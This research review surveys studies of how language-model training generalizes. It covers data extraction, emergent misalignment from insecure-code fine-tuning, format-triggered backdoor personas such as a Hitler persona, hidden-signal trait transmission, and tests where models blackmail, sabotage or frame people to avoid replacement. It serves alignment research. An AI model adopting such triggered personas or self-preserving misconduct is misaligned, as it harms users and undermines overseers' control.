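Chat software wraps each message in special markers, which developers usually introduce only in post-training. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted OLMo 2 13B with only the markers that open a user's turn. The model generated a question and then answered it. The researchers collected a million of these samples and searched the 939,000 examples from the first stage of the model's post-training for the closest match to each one.

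Barbero and colleagues matched samples by meaning, using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They counted a sample as memorized if its similarity to a training example was above 0.95, a threshold they chose by inspecting pairs. For example, one generated problem and one training example both ask for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. Their explanations are nearly identical, and in both, exponents have turned into ordinary digits, but several of the wrong multiple-choice options differ. The similarity in meaning is 0.986, while a standard comparison of the characters gives 0.699, well below the usual threshold of 0.9, and so would miss this case. Barbero and colleagues estimate that character comparisons undercount the extractable data by a factor of at least ten.

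The team also recovered some questions word for word from a model trained with reinforcement learning. This is surprising because this training rewards good answers and doesn't directly train the model to write the questions. The probability of the model generating some training questions still rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

Matching by meaning needs a baseline as much as verbatim extraction does. A model that has learned to write school algebra problems will sometimes write one very close to one of 939,000 examples, whether or not it memorized that example. The average similarity to the closest example was 0.857 without the user marker and 0.892 with it. The marker therefore brings the output closer to the post-training data, but that doesn't show how often a similar example from outside the data would pass the 0.95 threshold. The word-for-word matches and the shared formatting errors are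 better evidence of memorization.

The recovered data was also useful for training. Barbero and colleagues trained a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with one trained on the originals. The model trained on extracted examples scored higher on a test of grade-school mathematics (78% against 74%) but lower on a test of following instructions (50% against 66%).

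The extraction results fit lookup, recombination and a broad trait about equally well, so they don't show that the model's behaviour depends on the stored examples. A student who can recite the exercises in a textbook may also be able to solve new ones. The examples most likely to be memorized had similar examples in earlier training data or appeared in many versions, and such variety can also help a model learn a general method. To find out whether a trained behaviour is tied to particular cases, a tester would still need to compare matched trained and untrained scenarios.

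### Choosing between stored policies

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model to contain two policies, or rules for how to respond. They put the label A or B in front of each multiple-choice question and wrote responses for two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. Each response starts with the character's name. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on equal numbers of responses from both characters. The trained model used each name about half the time, then answered or refused as that character would.

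The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A, rewarding each correct answer. The questions under the two labels were identical, so different ideas about what the training changes lead to different predictions.

| What the training changes | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to label A only | Rises | Stays the same |
| Skill at answering the questions | Rises | Rises |
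| The choice between Alice and Bob | Rises | Falls to zero |

Training on label A raised accuracy on A from 0.40 to 0.63 and lowered accuracy on B from 0.40 to 0. The model always introduced itself as Alice, who refuses questions labelled B. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model adopted the Bob persona and accuracy on A fell to 0.

If each name comes up half the time and each character gets about 60% of its own questions right, accuracy should start at 0.30. The reported starting figure is 0.40, but the researchers measured accuracy by always taking the most probable token, which exaggerates any slight preference for one name. In preliminary runs in which they sampled from the model's probabilities, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60, as expected.

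A simple model explains why one character takes over. Suppose a language model is a fixed set of policies, where policy *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and earns an average reward *r*ᵢ. The weights depend on adjustable scores, and training changes each score at the rate

*w*ᵢ × (*r*ᵢ − average reward of the whole mixture)

If Alice and Bob each have a weight of 0.5, and Alice earns a reward of 0.6 on label A while Bob earns 0, the average reward is 0.3. Alice's score then rises at a rate of 0.15, and Bob's falls at the same rate. Bob's weight eventually goes to zero, although neither character's behaviour has changed.

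Training can favor one policy over another even when both earn the same reward. Suppose two policies both earn 0.6 and a third earns nothing, with starting weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The average reward is 0.36. Each policy's score changes at a rate equal to its weight times the difference between its reward and that average, so the first policy's score rises at 0.12 and the second's at 0.024. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that in this simple model, the policy that starts ahead always extends its lead. If real training works at all like this, earlier training could affect which of two equally rewarded goals a model ends up with.

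The researchers also built a version with six labels and 20 policies, each of which answered questions under three of the labels and refused the rest. After reinforcement learning on labels A, D and F, the model settled on the one policy that answered questions under all three. Its accuracy rose to about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on B, C and E. If the model had handled each label separately, the training would not have changed its behaviour on B, C and E.

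This result is best explained by the model selecting between whole stored policies. That is a small-scale version of a broad trait, since the name carries a set of behaviours from one label to another. But the researchers created those policies by writing the responses, tying each set to a name, and training the model to write the name before it answered. The same pattern appeared in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, and when two different question sets replaced the labels. These repetitions show that the construction is reliable, but they don't measure how often ordinary training produces a model like this.

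### Narrow training that spreads

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) studied a less artificial case. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further, on a small dataset of 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and came with no warning. The model then wrote insecure code in response to more than 80% of new coding requests.

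The fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it might propose that AI should enslave humans when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

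Lookup is a poor explanation for most of this. No coding request in the data resembles a question about ruling the world, and a model that copied the response to the most similar request would write code. A base model, which has had no post-training, did answer every question with code after the researchers fine-tuned it. But when they placed the questions inside a programming task, the base model trained on insecure code often gave misaligned answers, unlike one trained on secure code. Some of those answers are hard to classify. For example, code for a pop-up that invites the user to join a cult is both insecure and misaligned.

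The apparent intention behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself. When the researchers trained other models on the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for instance to teach a security class, the models didn't become broadly misaligned on the standard questions. Slipping flaws into someone's program unasked suggests something about an assistant's character that supplying a requested teaching example does not.

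In another experiment, researchers trained models only on number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil, leaving that instruction out of the training data. The trained models gave misaligned answers, most often when the question had the same format as the training data. But the sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a similar experiment in which researchers removed 34 such numbers. The sequences came from a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and they could still make another model misaligned. The second model probably didn't memorize its harmful responses from this data, since it contained only ordinary numbers.

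Models' internal activity provides further evidence. Betley and colleagues cite work that found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity that strengthens with training on insecure code and then appears in response to questions unrelated to code. Other researchers have changed how misaligned a model's answers are by adding or removing similar patterns, so the patterns affect the answers and don't merely correlate with them.

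A broad trait explains emergent misalignment best, although similarity to the training data also matters. All the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer as Python strings, which look like code, even those that had shown no misalignment on the original questions.

### Misbehaviour that depends on context

Because of this effect of format, standard questions can miss the misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training examples were insecure code. When the researchers told it to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 25.0% for that mixture and 22.3% for one with 20% insecure code. The corresponding rates for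 GPT-4.1 were 43.3% and 31.2%. Some misalignment remained in this format even when 5% of the training examples were insecure.

Training GPT-4o on the insecure code first and on 10,000 helpful conversations afterwards removed nearly all the misalignment. With the Python format, the misalignment rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it but still very low.

Another experiment comes close to a test of held-out combinations. The researchers wrote recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient if the dish included fish and were harmless otherwise, then trained GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the recipes included fish. Every training example was a recipe, so this training included no other kind of request about fish or the sea.

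| Topic | Recipe | Other question |
|---|---|---|
| Fish or the sea | Poisonous in training | 1.4% to 8.7% misaligned |
| Anything else | Harmless in training | 0% misaligned |

The figures on the right come from three pairs of questions that the researchers selected. When someone mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, but none were when the same remark was about a road trip. The model had evidently connected the topic with something more general than poisoned food. But more than 90% of its answers about the fishing trip were fine, so whatever it learned was far weaker than a rule to cause harm whenever someone mentions the sea.

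Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", which particular cues bring out. This resembles Alice and Bob, except that nobody wrote the second character. One could also describe it as lookup, with a seafood cue retrieving a whole way of behaving instead of a stored recipe. The two descriptions predict much the same answers from the model. A tester could distinguish them if it were possible to change the internal pattern for malice without changing the one for fish.

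GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code presented as educational gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Rewriting the questions to look like requests for teaching material raised the rate to 7.1%, though GPT-4o's rate on the rewritten questions was only 0.3%. A harmless explanation in the training data therefore doesn't always prevent a model from learning something harmful.

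### A persona assembled from facts

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a 2025 paper by some of the same researchers, gives the clearest case of a model inferring a whole from its parts. Its dataset has 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer, and 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions ask for the answer in an unusual format. After training on this dataset, GPT-4.1 normally still identified itself as ChatGPT, but when a request used the unusual format, it took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time in that format.

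Liking Wagner is harmless and common, but the 90 fine-tuning answers together fit one person, Hitler. The model had already learned in pretraining what else he said and did, so fine-tuning didn't have to teach the rest of the character. The result involves both recombination and retrieval, because the model had to put separate clues together to arrive at a persona it already had. A model that had learned nothing about Hitler could have memorized the same 90 answers without becoming any more dangerous.

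Dubiński and colleagues then tried to prevent this with inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes the unwanted behaviour seem appropriate. Developers hope the model then won't behave that way without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This suppressed the persona in nine of them when they were tested without the instruction, but those nine still identified as Hitler almost every time when it was included.

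Other instructions also brought the Hitler persona back. Models told never to adopt unexpected characters still adopted it at substantial rates. Under an instruction to be funny when roleplaying, some models never identified as Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. The models seem to match the surface wording of the instruction and, once it matches, adopt a broad persona. A different inoculation instruction suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar wording brought it back, so it is hard to predict how wide a range of wording will trigger it.

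### A bad character or a broken one

In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that narrow harmful training damages the character that post-training gave a model, rather than leading it to adopt a coherent bad persona. To test this, they fine-tuned three models on data such as bad medical advice and risky financial advice, then asked each fine-tuned model "Who are you?" 100 times. Most gave many different answers and often failed to name the right model or developer. In nearly every case, the models also did little better than chance at telling their own summaries of news articles from Claude's.

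The researchers deliberately damaged models' ability to recognize their own summaries by training them on that task with randomly assigned correct answers. Combining this with the harmful training led to more misalignment than the harmful training alone.

The repair experiments are harder to interpret. In GPT-4.1, training the model to recognize its own writing cut average misalignment from 0.49 to below 0.1. But training on general knowledge questions or on correct financial or medical advice worked about as well, and none of those has much to do with identity. Self-recognition training did better as prevention. When the researchers used it before training GPT-4.1 on the harmful data, it was the only one of the four kinds of training that reduced misalignment on all four measures.

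The original insecure-code experiment fits their account less well, because GPT-4.1 trained on that data usually identified itself correctly unless the researchers asked it to answer in a Python format. The two explanations may also be compatible, since a model with a weakened default character might adopt other characters more easily. The difference still matters for predicting behaviour, because a coherent persona would misbehave in ways that someone who knew the character could anticipate, while a model without a stable character might be inconsistent from one answer to the next.

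### Training on examples and training on reasons

If the effects of training on narrow bad behavior can spread through a broad trait, the effects of training on good behavior might too. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI can protect itself or its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of cases. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI always behaves well, but the rate fell only to 15%.

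They then generated responses to such scenarios under extra instructions, such as to think carefully about ethics and respect human decisions, and removed the instructions before training. These responses more often explained why the AI acted as it did. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set of about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

A very different dataset did as well with only 3 million tokens. It consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. The AI has no tools and nothing at stake, so these examples are much less like the test than the fictional scenarios were. If the model were only looking up similar training examples, the closest ones should have helped the most. The advice data also led to better results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour, which makes this some of the best evidence that a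 trained disposition can extend beyond the cases used to train it.

What the model learned from the advice is less clear. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values Claude should have. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%. The rewriting may have helped by adding better reasons or by improving the responses in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons.

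Some of the results suggest that Claude's good behaviour belongs partly to a persona. In one sabotage scenario, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a different name. After the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. They had expected that if a model had a fuller picture of the character, training it on some of the character's traits would bring out the rest. They compare this with an effect in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues.

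In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) separated explanations from examples more cleanly. In their experiment with cheese preferences, the model whose documents stressed affordability also preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the one whose documents stressed pro-American values took more pro-American positions on politics. The documents had less effect alone than when followed by the examples. The examples fit more than one reading, as in a maze where every door is red, and the documents determined which reading the model learned.

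This result is hard to explain as lookup among the cheese examples, since both models had the same examples. A value such as affordability that carries over from cheese to transport is a reusable part. Alternatively, the documents may have described a character and the examples led the model to play it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these readings, because the model needed only one value at a time.

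The same method worked on a more realistic problem. Li and colleagues tested two models on scenarios where an AI agent can do harm to avoid being replaced. The table shows how often the models misbehaved.

| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Explanatory documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The examples were short conversations, quite unlike the test scenarios. However, with many more examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents. The advantage of the documents may therefore be partly that they reduce the number of examples needed, at least on a test that both methods nearly solve.

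Li and colleagues also compared three documents with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third split them into more detailed rules and was as long as the second. The explanations and the added detail both reduced misbehaviour, but the explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a rule to excuse a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations.

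In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) got a different result. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on three constitutions that also shared five rules. The first gave no reasons, the second told the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them, and the third gave American interests as the reason for the other rules. They then rewarded the models for breaking the rules, either by answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems or by cheating on coding tasks.

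The reasons made little difference. After the first kind of reward, all three models were about equally harmful and gave similar arguments that the rule against harm didn't apply. The two versions trained on the coding tasks cheated about equally often. The three constitutions also didn't lead to large differences before the models were rewarded for breaking the rules.

Li and colleagues mostly measured whether training extends to new situations, while Khursheed and colleagues mostly measured whether it survives rewards for the opposite behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues explicitly don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating. The reasons given for the rules differed too. "America's lead in AI depends on trust" is a rather indirect reason not to help someone make a weapon, and further training often weakened the models' preference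 for America itself. Each constitution also had only one training run. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that any coherent reason makes rules generalize better. It suggests that the quality of the explanation, or something else about the data, matters more than whether there is one.

### Principles and values held out of training

In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected principles such as "generate responses that are friendly", using 125 for training and holding out 16 others for testing. In each training example, the model received a random selection of principles. It wrote a draft, criticized it against the principles and revised it if necessary. Rewards encouraged revisions that improved on the draft.

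On the held-out principles, another AI model rated the trained models' responses higher than those of models that were only given the same principles as instructions. Across five models, the trained versions won 82.5% to 94.7% of these comparisons, and 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons with models prompted to criticize and revise their drafts. The trained models also had an advantage on professional principles from medicine and finance.

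Memorized responses can't easily explain this result, because the model has to apply principles it never saw in training. But the held-out principles came from the same collection as the training ones, so many may have been similar. More importantly, the prompt contains the principles, just as a request for a blue ring names the colour and the shape. Bell and colleagues show that a model can learn a general procedure for following stated principles. Whether it has learned a goal depends on what it would do without them, which is a separate question.

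Language models may infer the wrong principle from examples when nobody states it. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) gave models examples of preferences in which a deep value always appeared with a superficial feature, then tested them on choices that separated the two. For example, a user might always choose answers that are both fair and formally worded. The model must then predict whether the user would choose a fair, casual answer or an unfair, formal one. A model that had learned the value would predict the fair one. All the tested models tended to follow the superficial feature instead. Telling them to prioritize the deeper value helped somewhat, but they still followed it less often than chance.

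This is the same problem as the red doors, and the result suggests that superficial features are easier for models to learn. A preference for formal wording can extend to new cases as consistently as a preference for fairness, so the result doesn't show that the model memorized its answers. The perfect overlap between formal wording and fairness was a deliberate worst case, since some fair answers in real data would be casual.

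Researchers have begun to measure how values relate to each other inside language models. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured how this changed their adherence to many others. Such measurements could show whether training on honesty, for example, also affects fairness, as we would expect if the models had learned a broad trait. They don't by themselves show what happens when two separately trained values conflict.

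*Geometry of Values* (2026) treats a learned preference between two values as a set of changes to the model's parameters. The researchers trained small Llama models on moral dilemmas that set one value against another, then added or subtracted the resulting parameter changes. In most cases with the larger model, this reversed which value the model put first and kept at least 96% of the performance of full training. A preference that can be added or removed this way is a separable part of the model in a fairly strong sense. However, reversing a trained preference is easier than settling a conflict between two values that training never set against each other.

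*Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), which studied ten values in five models, comes closest to that test. Ten values form 45 pairs, and collecting data on every pair takes a lot of work, so the researchers gave each value its own pattern in the model's internal activity. They fitted these patterns so that the difference between two of them indicates which value wins a conflict. They could then predict which value would win in pairs they had left out of the fitting.

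On the held-out pairs, the predictions averaged an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.81, depending on the model. AUROC is the chance that the method correctly ranks a response in which one value won against a response in which the other did, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method worked best when one of the values was helpfulness or autonomy, and worse when two protective values conflicted. This is decent evidence that models represent conflicts between values partly as differences between reusable parts, much as the maze agents valued objects partly as sums of features.

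But the researchers left those pairs out when fitting their own measurement, and the models' training data may have included the same conflicts many times. No published study seems to have trained a language model to resolve conflicts between some pairs of values, held out other pairings of the same values, and then measured how the model resolves the held-out conflicts. Such a study could, for example, train on 30 of the 45 pairs and compare behaviour on the other 15 with two predictions, one based on a single strength for each value and one based on the most similar trained conflict. Pretraining would still complicate the results, because web text already contains arguments about honesty and privacy. Comparing models trained on opposite priorities from the same starting point would help separate the effect of the new training from that of pretraining.
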